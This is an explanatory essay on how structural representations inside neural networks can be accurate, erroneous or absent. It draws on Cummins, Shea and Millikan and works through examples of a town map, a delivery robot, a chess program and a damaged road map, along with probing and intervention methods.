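# Misrepresentation and error in structural representations inside neural networks

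## How an internal structure can represent something, and how researchers read it

A structural representation is an internal state of a system that represents something partly because relations among its parts mirror relations in the thing represented. A street map works in a similar way, since two dots are close together on the map when the places they stand for are close together in the town. Philosophers of cognitive science developed the idea to explain how brain states can be about places and events outside the brain. Some of them now apply it to artificial neural networks, the trained programs behind chatbots and game-playing systems.

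When a neural network proposes an illegal move in a board game or puts a city in the wrong place, the mistake can be described as an error in an internal map. Whether that description is correct depends on what is inside the network. In machine learning, the word "representation" covers almost any internal encoding of an input. As Landau and Keren (2026) point out in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, philosophers also require that the state play the right part in the system and that a theory explain what separates a correct representation from an error.

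### Four towns and four vectors

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers, and each layer computes new numbers from those it receives from the layer before. The number a unit produces for a given input is its activation, and the list of activations across a layer is an activation vector. In a layer with three units, each activation vector is a point in three-dimensional space, so two vectors can be near each other or far apart.

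Language models are neural networks trained to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The network receives the beginning of a text and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Training compares those probabilities with the token that actually followed and adjusts the network's connections. The same procedure works on lists of game moves or of the turns taxis take.

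In a hypothetical layer with three units, the names of four towns produce these vectors: Alder (1, 1, 1), Birch (2, 1, 1), Cedar (2, 2, 2) and Dunmore (4, 1, 0). On the ground, Birch is 30 km east of Alder, Cedar is 40 km north of Birch, and Dunmore is 100 km east of Alder. The table compares the straight-line distances between the towns with those between their vectors.

| Pair | Between towns (km) | Between vectors |
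|---|---|---|
| Alder–Birch | 30 | 1.00 |
| Birch–Cedar | 40 | 1.41 |
| Alder–Cedar | 50 | 1.73 |
| Birch–Dunmore | 70 | 2.24 |
| Cedar–Dunmore | 81 | 3.00 |
| Alder–Dunmore | 100 | 3.16 |

Both columns rise from top to bottom, so whenever one pair of towns is closer together than another, its vectors are too. The proportions match only roughly. Cedar and Dunmore are 2.7 times as far apart as Alder and Birch, while their vectors are 3 times as far apart.

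This is a structural correspondence, a mapping that preserves relations. The philosopher Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, gives an exact definition. Call the internal items that may do the representing the vehicles (here, the activation vectors). Let V be a relation among vehicles and H a relation among things in the world. V corresponds structurally to H if some function f maps the vehicles onto the things so that, for all vehicles vᵢ and vⱼ,

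V(vᵢ, vⱼ) ↔ H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ)).

This means the vehicles stand in one relation exactly when the things they map to stand in the other. The definition also covers relations among four items, like the one in the table (the first item is closer to the second than the third is to the fourth).

### Why a correspondence is not enough

The table does not yet show that the network represents the towns. With distance fixed as the relation on both sides, the match is a real finding, since only one of the 24 ways of pairing four vectors with four towns preserves the order of the distances. But if we are free to choose the relation, we can always produce a match. For example, we could pair four pebbles with the towns and call one pair of pebbles "closer" than another whenever the matching towns are closer. Shea points out that, in this sense, the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London already corresponded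 to the settlements and rivers of India before the colonial survey mapped them. Gröger and colleagues, whose 2026 paper Landau and Keren discuss, proved that accidental matches between a model's activations and outside properties become more numerous as models grow. Most theorists therefore add a second condition, called exploitation, which requires the system to rely on the correspondence in a way that explains its success at a task. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, divides this condition into two questions, whether later processing is sensitive to the relation among the vehicles and whether success depends on how well that relation matches the one outside.

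The answer to both questions seems to be yes in the standard case, the "place cells" of a rat's hippocampus. Each place cell fires when the rat is at a particular spot, and cells for neighbouring spots tend to activate one another. Before the rat sets off, its place cells fire in sequences that trace possible routes, and current evidence suggests that the rat uses these sequences to plan. Vervet monkeys have separate alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. One can define a relation among the calls that mirrors how high off the ground each predator lives, but the monkeys don't use this relation, so for Shea it represents nothing.

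Some accounts are stricter. Lee and Calder (2023), in *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, also require that the system can use the structure "offline", as in planning, and that it can detect a mismatch. On their account, the match need only be as close as the task demands.

### Probes and interventions

Nobody can see towns in a list of several thousand activations. Researchers therefore use a probe, a small separate model that they train to predict a chosen property from a network's activations. They train it on examples whose answers they know and test it on examples that they held back. A linear probe computes

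p = softmax(W h + b),

where h is the activation vector at one layer, W is a matrix of learned weights and b is a list of learned constants. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities, one for each possible answer. For a numerical property such as latitude, researchers leave out the softmax and use W h + b directly.

The four towns show why the held-back examples matter. If h₁, h₂ and h₃ are the three activations, the formula 30h₁ + 10h₂ − 10h₃ − 30 gives every town's distance east of Alder exactly, and 40h₂ − 40 gives its distance north. This exact fit doesn't prove that the activations represent the towns' positions, because with three units and four towns placed like these, some choice of weights would fit any positions, even random ones. The first real test would be to predict the position of a fifth town that was not used to fit the weights.

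Even a probe that passes shows only that a variable can be recovered from the network's state, not whether the network's own processing uses it. Wu (2026) draws this distinction in *Map Users and Mapmakers*. More complex probes may be more accurate, but they risk picking up features that the network does not use, according to the survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025).

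Researchers study how a network uses an internal structure through interventions, in which they change the network's activations and observe how its output changes. In an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick that Williams describes, the researchers took the vector that a language model added internally when it went from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector while the model was processing "China" pushed it towards "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, so the mechanism is evidently more complicated than one addition.

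Interventions can also mislead. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain that later components sometimes partly compensate for a disabled one, and that an effect on the output shows that a component matters but not what it does. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) discusses a further danger, that the altered activations may be unlike any the network produces by itself. They can then set off pathways that are inactive in normal operation.

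### Five diagnoses of one collision

A hypothetical delivery robot works in an office building. A neural network receives images from its camera and outputs steering commands. At a junction where the corridor continues to the right, the robot turns left and hits a wall.

The network may have misrepresented the junction. A representation's content is the state of affairs it would fit exactly, and its target is what it has the job of representing on that occasion. Misrepresentation is a mismatch between the two. Here, the network contains a floor plan that normally guides the steering, and the plan puts the opening at this junction on the left. Two findings together would support this diagnosis. First, researchers can use probes to decode "opening on the left" from the activations just before the turn. Second, the robot turns right when researchers change the activations so that the probes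 decode "right", while leaving readings of other properties, such as speed, unchanged. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, calls this a "correct" intervention and treats the expected kind of improvement in the output as the mark of misrepresentation.

That test reveals only the errors that affect the task. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, imagines a map of Toronto that shows the highways correctly and everything else wrongly. A driver who keeps to the highways does as well with it as with a perfect map. Similarly, a robot that delivers only to the second floor could have a badly wrong map of the third floor without ever hitting anything.

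The robot may also have no floor plan. Perhaps it learned to turn left after passing a fire extinguisher, a habit that worked on every training trip. This is absent representation. No internal structure has the function of representing the layout, so the turn is a mistake but no internal map is in error. Researchers would suspect this if probes could not recover the layout of corridors that were new to the probes, or if probes could recover the layout but erasing that information (Harding's "ablate" intervention) left the robot's driving unchanged everywhere. Moving the fire extinguisher would be an easy extra check. A failed probe is weak evidence by itself, because the layout might be present in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

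The diagnosis changes again if builders closed off the left-hand corridor last week and the engineers had trained the network to imitate human drivers. The network might then have an accurate map of where drivers usually turned, which matched the openings until the wall went up. A researcher who expected a map of walls would count it as wrong, although it accurately represents a different target. Williams raises the same possibility for language models, whose internal arrangement of colour words may match the colours only because the statistics of how people use those words match them too. The proposed test is to adjust the internal structure to fit each candidate more closely in turn, and to compare the effects on performance. Performance has to be measured on the task the network was trained to do. If a closer fit to past routes makes the robot a better imitator and a closer fit to the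 walls does not, the evidence favours a map of routes.

In faulty use, the representation is accurate but later processing ignores or mishandles it. Yetman again uses a map of Toronto as the example. This time the map is correct, but its user aligns the compass rose opposite to a real compass and so reliably gets lost. In the robot, researchers using probes would correctly decode "opening on the right", and the fault would be in the layers that turn the plan into a steering command. Repairing those layers without changing the plan would correct the turn. If the layers swap left and right, changing the plan to wrongly show the opening on the left would also correct it. An improvement after an intervention is therefore evidence of misrepresentation only if the intervention made the plan more accurate.

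The reversed compass also bears on a disagreement about what representation is. Harding requires that a representation carry information, be used by the system, and be capable of misrepresenting, the last because errors in a representation should help to explain the system's failures. Yetman leaves out the last criterion because the same map can produce reliable success or reliable failure depending on the procedure that uses it. Researchers diagnosing the robot's crash need evidence about the steering layers as well as the plan, but they don't need to settle this disagreement. If the steering ignored the plan at every junction and the robot used it for nothing else, then on the exploitation view the plan would not represent the layout at all, and the diagnosis would be a missing representation rather than faulty use of one.

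Much of the evidence for all these diagnoses comes from probes, and Hu and colleagues insist that every inference about a network's mechanism depends on the method of measurement. Suppose a probe decodes "opening on the left", which seems to explain the crash. Researchers then train another probe on corridors from the whole building, and it decodes "right" from the same activations. Changing the activations that the first probe relies on doesn't affect the steering, but changing those that the second relies on makes the robot turn. These results favour probe error, in which the wrong reading comes from the probe rather than the network. They remove the evidence for misrepresentation but don't explain the collision, which might still be due to faulty use or a slipping wheel.

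## A chess program that builds the wrong board: content, target and error

A wrong floor plan was one possible cause of the robot's collision. Calling the plan wrong meant comparing the layout it showed with the layout it was supposed to show. *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (Cummins, 1996) builds a theory of error on this comparison. The main example is an ordinary chess program written by hand, so we can inspect every part that matters.

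### The position after M

The program stores positions in a table, POS(row, column), in which each entry is either a piece or zero. In position P1, White has a king on g6, a bishop on f7 and a knight on e6, and Black has only a king, on g8. The bishop is giving check, and the program, playing White, expects the black king to go to h8. White's pieces cover every square next to h8, so the game could then end in stalemate, a draw in which the player to move is not in check but has no legal move. To avoid this, the program considers moving its own king to f5, after which it expects the black king to go to h7. These three moves are labeled M, and the resulting position is P2.

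To judge M, the program's look-ahead routine needs a table of P2. It builds a table of a different position, P3, which is a stalemate. It therefore concludes that M leads to a draw and rejects a good move. (Chess players will notice that it is White's turn after M, whereas P3 is a stalemate only if Black is to move. The table has no entry for whose turn it is, and the argument doesn't depend on it.)

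The table's content is P3, the arrangement that would fit the table exactly. Its target is P2, because the routine built the table to represent the position after M. The error is the mismatch between P3 and P2, and it explains why the program rejected the move.

Cummins holds that function fixes the target. In a hand-written program the function is visible in the code, where a variable might be named POSITION_AFTER_M. Every later step treats this variable's value as the position after M, whatever that value is. Cummins remarks that we name variables after their targets. But a target can depend on the world as well as the program's design, since the target of a variable for the current position is whatever position is on the board at the time.

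The table's structure fixes its content. It represents P3 because its entries are arranged like the pieces in P3. Shea discusses another of Cummins's examples, a toy car that steers along a walled track without detecting the walls. As the car moves, a pin travels along a curved slot in a card, and the pin's sideways position sets the steering. The car gets through a track whose bends match the slot but would hit a wall on a different track, even though the card and its content would be the same.

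Different things fix a representation's content and its target, so the same representation can be correct in one role and wrong in another. If the pieces stood as in P3, the table of P3 would be correct as the value of CURRENT_POSITION. Cummins makes the same point with Pavlov's dog, which has learned to expect food when a bell rings. If the bell activates a representation of food, that is not an error in the part of the dog's brain that represents what is coming next, but it would be an error in a part that represents the current sound.

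Error is also different from falsehood. Psychologists have found that people recognise letters more easily in words or pronounceable non-words than alone. In Cummins's example, an exam question asks for the best description of this effect, and a student who remembers only the part about words answers that people recognise letters more easily in words than alone. The answer is true, but it is an error because the target was the more general finding. A table of a checkmate that a program is searching for does not match the current board, but it may still be correct because its target is the goal position.

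The target depends on what the design assumes the variable will contain. Cummins rejects the simpler view that the target is whatever the system needs to represent to succeed, because a program can succeed by luck. For example, it might misrepresent a move's consequences, wrongly reject the move, and so avoid a trap.

### Kinds of error

Some errors are unavoidable. Imagine a cruder program that stores one square for each kind of white piece. When White has two knights, every record the program can make is wrong. In *More about Error*, a later chapter of the same book, Cummins borrows a term from tennis and calls this a forced error. A system makes a forced error in using r to represent t when:

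1. R is the system's scheme for representing things of t's kind.
2. The system applies r, which belongs to R, to t.
3. Nothing in R represents t.

For an unforced error, only the last line changes:

1. R is the system's scheme for representing things of t's kind.
2. The system applies r, which belongs to R, to t.
3. Something in R represents t, but r does not.

The table of P3 is an unforced error, because POS can hold P2 just as easily. A zoologist who knows about voles makes the same kind of error by mistaking one for a mouse, but someone who has never heard of voles may have no better option.

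A system can have an adequate scheme and still be unable to use it fully. English grammar sets no limit on how deeply clauses can be embedded, but listeners lose track at a depth of about three. Better processing can remove unforced errors, but forced errors remain until the system acquires a new scheme. Developmental psychologists have disagreed about which kind of error first-graders make when they get arithmetic word problems wrong. Followers of Piaget think the children cannot yet represent the problems correctly, while their opponents blame mistakes in processing.

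An intervention can sometimes show that a neural network could have represented the position correctly. If researchers set the activations to a pattern that stands for the true position and the network then moves correctly, it had the capacity to avoid the original error. If it still moves incorrectly, the result is harder to interpret, because the researchers may have chosen the wrong pattern.

The size of an error is also separate from its seriousness, which depends on how much the outcome relies on accuracy. Treating mass as weight can produce large errors that don't matter if the task is only to find the heavier of two nearby objects, while a very small error in identifying a mushroom can be fatal.

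Cummins therefore distinguishes the accuracy of a representation from its effectiveness. Crows greatly outnumber hawks, so a field mouse that quickly flees from both makes more errors than one that takes the time to tell them apart, but it may still do better. Light bends at the surface of the water, so a trout sees an insect above the surface in the wrong place. If the trout's jumping routine already compensates for this, a visual system that represented the insect's true position would make the trout miss.

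In a 2003 paper on scientific models, the philosopher Mauricio Suárez drew a further distinction, between mistargeting and inaccuracy. Mistargeting is a mistake about which thing a representation stands for. For example, a person might mistake Velázquez's portrait of Pope Innocent X for a picture of a friend who looks like the pope. An inaccurate representation has the right subject but gets some of its features wrong. Newton's mechanics, for instance, represents the solar system slightly wrongly because it leaves out relativity.

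Cummins's definition of error covers both an inaccurate representation of the right target and an accurate representation of the wrong one, and either could explain the chess program's table. The program may have followed M but put some pieces on the wrong squares, or it may have correctly worked out the position after a different sequence of moves and stored the result under M. A programmer would look for the first fault in the code that moves pieces and the second in the code that stores results. A researcher who mistook the robot's map of past routes for a faulty map of walls would also be assigning a representation the wrong target.

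### Theories that leave no room for error

Earlier theories of content had trouble with cases as simple as mistaking a horse for a cow. According to a causal theory, an internal state represents whatever causes it. Suppose someone sees a horse on a dark night, and it causes the state that cows usually cause. We want to say that they misrepresented the horse as a cow. But horses at night also cause the state, so on this theory its content seems to be "cow or horse", and they made no mistake. The philosopher Jerry Fodor named this the disjunction problem.

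It doesn't help to choose the strongest correlation. As Shea notes, for any state R and any two conditions C₁ and C₂,

P(C₁ or C₂ | R) ≥ P(C₁ | R).

If the state occurs 100 times, 90 times with a cow and 10 times with a horse, its correlation with cows is 0.9 and its correlation with "cow or horse" is 1. The content that allows for no error always correlates with the state at least as strongly as any other content.

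Fred Dretske tried to avoid the problem by counting only the correlations that held while the animal was learning. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, argues that this leads to a dilemma. If the correlation during learning has to be perfect, the content is definite, but real animals make mistakes while they learn. If a weaker correlation is enough, a state in a bird's brain may correlate to different degrees with houseflies, flies, prey and small dark moving specks, and the theory gives no way to choose among them.

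Cummins thinks the trouble affects every theory on which use determines content. He mainly opposes conceptual role semantics, on which a representation's meaning consists in the inferences and other transitions it makes possible in the system. The chess program's use of its table includes applying it to the position after M and then rejecting the king move. If use determines content, this episode helps determine the table's content, so it can't also be a misuse. On such a theory, any evidence that the program is playing chess badly is better evidence that it is playing some other game well. Cummins calls this game "schess".

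A defender could say that only ideal use counts, but we can't know which uses fall short of the ideal before deciding whether the game is chess or schess. Excluding only breakdowns and memory shortages doesn't help either, since many errors come from sound procedures working with incomplete information. The program does make errors relative to a chess interpretation and none relative to a schess interpretation, but in that case something other than use has fixed the interpretation.

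Cummins admits that in some cases the choice of interpretation hardly matters. A calculator given 19, 18 and 25 should carry 2 from the units column and get 62. If it carries 1 and gets 52, we can call it an adder that misrepresented the carry or a "shmadder" that worked correctly, and both descriptions fit its behaviour equally well. Error becomes important when we want to separate bad information from bad reasoning. If we give Sherlock Holmes false facts, he will reason perfectly and accuse the wrong person. A theory that cannot distinguish the facts he is given from his reasoning will have trouble explaining why he does well on his other cases.

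The argument is convincing against theories that count every actual use, but weaker against theories that count only some uses and select them without first interpreting the system. A developer could write thousands of versions of the program, keep those that won games under the rules of chess, and delete the rest, all without interpreting a single table. The record of wins would favour chess over schess, and a table that failed to match the position could then count as an error.

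### Which reading of the table?

Cummins proposes instead that structure fixes content. The philosopher Ruth Millikan (2000), in *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes*, objects that his representations have the same problem as the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade, which match almost anything until someone chooses how to read them. Under the right reading, the program's table could represent any chess position.

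Suppose the four piece symbols keep their meanings, and a reading rule assigns each of the table's 64 entries to a different square. For the table of P3 to represent P2 correctly, the rule must assign each of the four occupied entries to the square where that piece stands in P2. The other 60 entries can be assigned to the remaining squares in any order, so there are 60!, or about 8 × 10⁸¹, rules under which the table represents P2 without error.

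Most of these rules scatter neighbouring entries across the board. If we require neighbouring entries to stand for neighbouring squares, only eight rules remain, the rotations and reflections of the board. None of them turns P3 into P2, because P3 is a stalemate and the black king in P2 has legal moves. With no pawns on the board, rotating or reflecting a position preserves every attack, so a stalemate remains a stalemate. Cummins's conclusion that the table misrepresents P2 therefore holds under this modest restriction. But something has to make neighbourhood the relation that counts and select one of the eight remaining rules. In the chess program, only the code that uses the table can do this, for example by adding one to the column number to move a king one square to the right.

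Millikan concludes more generally that a representation's content depends on how its "consumer", Millikan's term for the part of the system that uses it, is supposed to read it. This doesn't reintroduce schess, because the reading that counts is the one that evolution, learning or a designer fitted the consumer to make, and the consumer may fail to make it. Cummins instead allows a map to be correct even if its user holds it upside down. Millikan finds this peculiar, since a system could then break down because it used a correct representation.

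The difference between the two views matters less for diagnosing faulty use than it may seem. On both views, a driver who misreads a compass still has an accurate map, provided the driver was supposed to read it in the usual way. The views differ when a network's steering layers have learned from the start to treat left as right. On Millikan's view, an internal plan that looks reversed to a researcher could then be correct.

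Millikan's own theory also requires a structural match between representations and what they represent. Shea (2013) argues in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement* that this requirement does not help determine content. The system's functions determine what each representation stands for, and some structural match then follows automatically because such matches are so plentiful.

### Past success as the source of content

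Structure plays a larger role in Shea's later account. The network or animal must have what Shea calls a task function, an outcome that it reliably reaches from various starting points and that is explained by natural selection, learning from feedback, survival or deliberate design. The correspondence that the system exploited to achieve that outcome then determines the content. For example, the delay between the firing of two place cells in a rat might correspond to a distance of 1 cm. The match need only have been approximate on the occasions when the rat succeeded. Even if the same delays matched differences in brightness more closely, they would still represent distance, because distance explains how the rat got to the food.

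Cummins had already raised three objections to theories that tie content to usefulness, mainly with an earlier theory of Millikan's in mind. One is that errors can be useful, as with the nervous field mouse. Shea can accept this. Prey animals often dart away from harmless noises, but the habit persisted because of the rare occasions when a predator was present. The content is therefore about predators, and the many false alarms are misrepresentations by an animal that is working normally.

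Another objection is that usefulness can't distinguish between things that occur together, such as flies and small dark specks. Shea replies that selection is a causal process. A frog survives because it has eaten something nutritious, and the colour of its meal contributes nothing. This is a good answer for specks, but Shea accepts that it leaves some contents partly indeterminate.

Cummins's remaining objection is that a map's match with the terrain explains its usefulness, not the other way round. Shea can agree, and add that past success only settles which of the map's many matches is its content. But Cummins also argues that if the match fully explains the map's usefulness, refusing to call the map a representation until it has a history adds nothing to the explanation. This objection is strongest for a map that guides a successful first journey. Shea answers that the outcome must count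 as a success for the system, and that in simple systems only a history can make it one, though a short history may be enough.

Shea's account also allows for forced error, which Cummins thought theories of this kind could not do. The match can be approximate, so a scheme can get its content from successes even if it never fitted its target exactly in any of them.

### Must the system notice its own errors?

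Some philosophers think that a history is not enough for representation, and that a system must also be able to detect its own errors. Fodor observed that a frog will go on snapping at small pellets forever, whereas a person who swats at a speck can discover the mistake and recover. Mark Bickhard made the ability to detect error a test for any scientific theory of content. Paweł Gładziejewski, who works on theories that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input, includes error detection among the conditions for structural representation, as Lee and Calder do. Bielecka and Miłkowski, in *Representationalism and Rationality*, treat error detection as evidence of which contents a system has. They also point out that a simple feedback loop can correct a system's behaviour without being sensitive to content. Checking a model for consistency against several sources of feedback is better evidence.

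Buckner turns the idea into a theory on which a state's content is the property that error-correcting learning would make it track better, if learning changed the state at all. Buckner's three-year-old daughter saw a tiger at the zoo and called it a big kitty. On a theory that looks only at her past and present responses, her concept might cover tigers as well as cats. Buckner says that it already means cat, because children reliably learn to exclude tigers after making this mistake. This learning doesn't require a teacher to supply the right answer each time. An animal that takes a plastic decoy for a duck expects quacking and can tell from the silence that something is wrong.

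This is an appealing solution to the disjunction problem for animals that keep learning, but it would be too strong as a condition on all misrepresentation. The chess program cannot discover that its table is wrong and will build the same table whenever it runs the same code, yet the wrong table explains the rejected move. Buckner's own claim covers only one sophisticated kind of content in whole agents and leaves room for simpler kinds in simpler systems.

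A neural network falls between these cases. During training it learns from its prediction errors, much as Buckner's theory requires. After training, developers often leave its connections fixed. The network may then, like the frog, indefinitely repeat an error that further training would have removed.

### Networks without named variables

A trained network's activations are unlabelled numbers. No programmer has given any of them a name such as POSITION_AFTER_M or assigned a group of them to represent the board. Cummins derives a system's possible targets from its fixed design, not from the information it happens to hold. But he acknowledges that researchers who model the mind with neural networks need not accept this distinction. In such a network, the same connections store what it has learned and determine how it processes new inputs.

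The function therefore has to come from training or from the task. Shea counts learning from feedback as a source of functions, and notes that in trained networks a useful correspondence can arise at the same time as the success it helps to explain. Suppose a network learns to predict the next move from written records of chess games, and training keeps the connections that improve its predictions. If the predictions improved because certain activations matched the pieces on the board, the board is the target of those activations, and a mismatch is an error. If they improved because the activations matched the moves that players usually make after a familiar opening, the target is that pattern of play. In that case, the activations could be accurate even when the network proposes an illegal move.

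In ordinary games these two explanations often predict the same moves, so researchers need unusual positions to tell them apart. The engineers' intentions do not settle the question either. They may want a program that plays legally, but that is a task for the whole system, and the network could perform it to some extent without any part having the job of tracking the board. For language models there is also the question of whether the target is the world or the text about it.

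When researchers train a probe to decode the pieces and label its output "current position", the label names the probe's target, because they trained the probe to match the board. Whether the network's activations have the same target depends on why the network's predictions improved in training.

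## A map made worse step by step: when poor representation becomes no representation

The chess program's table of P3 misrepresented P2, but it still showed the right four pieces on a board of the right size. A structure can fit its target so much worse than this that we may doubt it represents the target at all. A small map with numbers makes it easier to look for the point where this happens.

### Five towns on a road

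Five towns lie along a straight road. Town A is at the western end, and B, C, D and E are 10, 40, 90 and 110 km east of it. An accurate map has five dots spaced in proportion to these distances, with the town's name beside each dot.

We damage the map by moving the names and leaving the dots where they are. First, we swap D and E. Next, we move C to the western end, which pushes A and B one dot to the east. Finally, we draw all five names from a hat, and they come out in the order B, A, E, D, C.

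The five towns form ten pairs. If t is the true distance between the towns in a pair and m is their distance on the map, the correlation between the two lists of distances is

r = Σ(m − m̄)(t − t̄) / √(Σ(m − m̄)² · Σ(t − t̄)²),

where m̄ and t̄ are the averages. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 when long distances on the map are no more likely than short ones to go with long distances on the ground. Since the dots stay where they are, both lists always contain the same ten distances, with an average of 60 km, and the formula reduces to r = (Σmt − 36,000) / 11,000. After the first swap, Σmt is 45,800, so r is 0.89.

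We can also use the map to answer 30 questions of the form "Is B or D nearer to C?" and 10 of the form "Which of these two towns is further east?" The last row of the table is for a mirror image of the accurate map, which reverses the dots as well as the names but still has "west" printed on its left edge.

| Map | Names from left to right | Correlation of distances | "Which is nearer?" | "Which is further east?" |
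|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | A B C D E | 1.00 | 30 of 30 | 10 of 10 |
| D and E swapped | A B C E D | 0.89 | 27 of 30 | 9 of 10 |
| C also moved to the end | C A B E D | 0.59 | 21 of 30 | 7 of 10 |
| Names drawn from a hat | B A E D C | 0.00 | 12 of 30 | 6 of 10 |
| Mirror image | E D C B A | 1.00 | 30 of 30 | 0 of 10 |

A strict structural correspondence either holds or fails, and swapping D and E breaks it. But four of the ten distances are still exact, and the other six are each wrong by only 20 km. In *More about Error*, Cummins therefore replaces the choice between correct and incorrect with degrees of accuracy. One map can be more accurate than another, although it would be odd to call it "more true".

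The philosophers O'Brien and Opie give a looser definition, which requires only that a mapping preserve some relations among some of the parts. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017) adopt it in *Structural representations* and treat similarity as a matter of degree. By this standard, every arrangement of the five names has some similarity to the road. In any arrangement, at least three names will be in the right order or exactly reversed, so the map will correctly show one town lying between two others. Even the order from the hat puts D between C and E.

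The amount of similarity also depends on how we measure it. The order A, C, D, B, E has a correlation of −0.06, slightly worse than the order from the hat, but we can use it to answer 14 of the "nearer" questions correctly instead of 12.

### The mirror-image map

The mirror image shows every distance correctly. A courier could use it to choose the nearest customer or estimate the fuel for a trip. But a courier in C who wants to reach D will drive west and arrive in B, and every other trip will also start in the wrong direction. The names from the hat are a better guide to direction, although their distances don't correlate with the true ones.

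Whether the mirror image is accurate therefore depends on which relations it represents. It is perfect if it represents only distances, but wrong about every pair of towns if it also represents directions.

On a straight road, the courier could correct the map by turning it upside down. If the edges had no labels, we might blame the courier for holding it the wrong way round, which would be faulty use of an accurate map. The printed "west" makes the map itself wrong. (Turning a mirror-image map of a whole region would not correct it, because a rotation cannot undo a reflection in two dimensions.)

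Kiefer and Hohwy (2017), in *Content and misrepresentation in hierarchical generative models*, distinguish a map whose structure is wrong from a good map that its user lines up wrongly with the world, for example by mistaking their own location on it. The mirror image has something in common with both. Its distances are correct, but its labels line it up with the road in reverse.

### A bad map or no map?

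Suppose someone finds a card with the names in the order B, A, E, D, C. It might be a very bad map of the road, an accurate map of a different road whose towns have the same initials, or a seating plan. The card looks the same in all three cases, but it misrepresents the road only in the first.

Similarity alone can't determine which case this is. Kiefer and Hohwy point out that if a model represented only the hypothetical world that its structure fits exactly, it could never misrepresent anything. Misrepresentation requires an independent standard of comparison, but that standard need not be the actual world. For example, a map of a fictional country can be wrong about the country in the novel.

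This standard depends partly on the names. Without them, the map is five correctly spaced dots, identical at every stage of the damage except the mirror image. If each dot then stands for whichever town gives the best overall fit, the map is always perfect. The changes count as damage only because each name ties its dot to a particular town, however bad the fit.

This is a problem for anyone who thinks, as Kiefer and Hohwy do, that the parts of a structural representation get their content from their places in the whole. In a neural network, something has to play the role of the names. For a language model, it might be the fact that a certain activation vector appears when the model processes the word "Paris".

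### Similarity better than chance

Kiefer and Hohwy treat misrepresentation as a divergence against a background of similarity "sufficient to ground content". They don't say how much similarity is sufficient. A natural suggestion is that the structure must match its target better than a random arrangement would.

There are 120 ways to write five names beside five dots. On average, they have a correlation of exactly 0 and give the right answer to half of the questions. Only three of the 120 (2.5%) have a correlation as high as that of the map with D and E swapped, while fifteen (12.5%) do as well as the next map. By the usual 5% standard in statistics, only the first of these two maps is better than chance.

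This is a poor place to draw the boundary, partly because it depends on the number of towns. A correlation of 0.59 could easily arise by chance with five towns, but would very rarely do so with fifty. It would be strange if the smaller map failed to represent its road only because the road had too few towns for a statistical test.

Chance can also produce a good match. One of the 120 orders is the accurate map, but if someone drew that order from the hat for a seating plan, the plan would still not be a map. By contrast, a courier who follows the order B, A, E, D, C will get lost because of what the card shows, even though its distances match no better than chance. Comparing a structure with random orders gives evidence about whether a match is an accident, but not about whether the structure is a representation.

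### Success that rises and falls with similarity

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski look instead at how similarity affects the system's success. They use the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation, on which one variable causes another if, in some circumstances, an intervention on the first alone would change the second. If the system exploits the similarity between the vehicle and its target, then increasing that similarity should make the system more successful at some task, and decreasing it should make the system less successful.

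Gładziejewski and Miłkowski use the rat's hippocampal map as their example. They imagine researchers putting a rat in a maze it has already learned and distorting the pattern in which its place cells fire together. The rat should get worse at finding food, roughly in proportion to the distortion.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski argue that the firing pattern alone determines what the rat does, but that the rat's success also depends on whether the pattern matches the maze. The researchers changed only the pattern, but if they then rebuilt the maze to match it, the rat would find the food again. In the same way, a courier's damaged map would become accurate if the towns moved to where it showed them.

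They expect the relation between X and Y to hold only within a limited range. Beyond some point, extra detail makes a map slow or hard to use, and a statistical model that fits its data too closely makes worse predictions. Similarity can therefore be causally important even if more of it would not always help.

On this view, the order from the hat can be a misrepresentation despite its correlation of 0, because whether a map represents depends on how success would change if the map changed, not on how good the map is now. If the courier relies on the card, moving the names back towards their proper places will improve the deliveries. Moving them will make no difference to the deliveries if the courier never looks at the card, or if the card is a seating plan.

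Lee and Calder take a similar view and describe accuracy as the overlap between content and target. They give the example of a rat in an unfamiliar maze, whose map developed in response to the maze where it was trained. The content of the map is the old maze and its target is the new one. If the two mazes are completely different, the overlap may be close to zero, but the rat still has a map and takes wrong turns because it uses that map. In a second rat, whose place cells have never formed a stable pattern, the cells' activity might fit the new maze equally badly, but this rat has no map that could be wrong.

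One weakness of the test is that it needs a measure of similarity, and the right measure depends on the task. Replacing the accurate map with its mirror image leaves the correlation of distances at 1 but ruins every trip that depends on direction. If we instead define similarity as the share of questions the courier answers correctly, it cannot explain the courier's success at answering them, because the two are the same thing. Cummins warns against defining accuracy as effectiveness for a related reason, which is that we could no longer say that greater accuracy sometimes requires more resources than it is worth. Researchers need to choose a measure that suits the task before they look at how well the system does.

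The second weakness is that the test works only if we already know the target, because X is similarity to the target. If we redraw the card to match a different road, the courier will do better on that road. We can use the test to compare proposed targets, but something else has to determine which one is the target on a particular occasion.

### Detectors and Facchin's doubts

Making a map worse can also reveal that a system is not using it as a map. A thermostat's metal strip bends as the temperature changes, switching the heating on or off. The strip's shapes correspond structurally to temperatures, since its shape at 33 °C is closer to its shape at 34 °C than to its shape at 17 °C. The philosopher Morgan argued in 2014 that structural representations are therefore no different from detectors, mechanisms that trigger a response to a particular condition.

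Gładziejewski and Miłkowski answer by imagining a change to the strip that makes its shape at 33 °C more like its shape at 17 °C. If each shape still switches the heating correctly, the thermostat works as well as before, so its success never depended on the similarity among the shapes. A courier with a separate card of directions for each town could likewise shuffle the cards without getting lost, but would get lost if the names on the map were shuffled.

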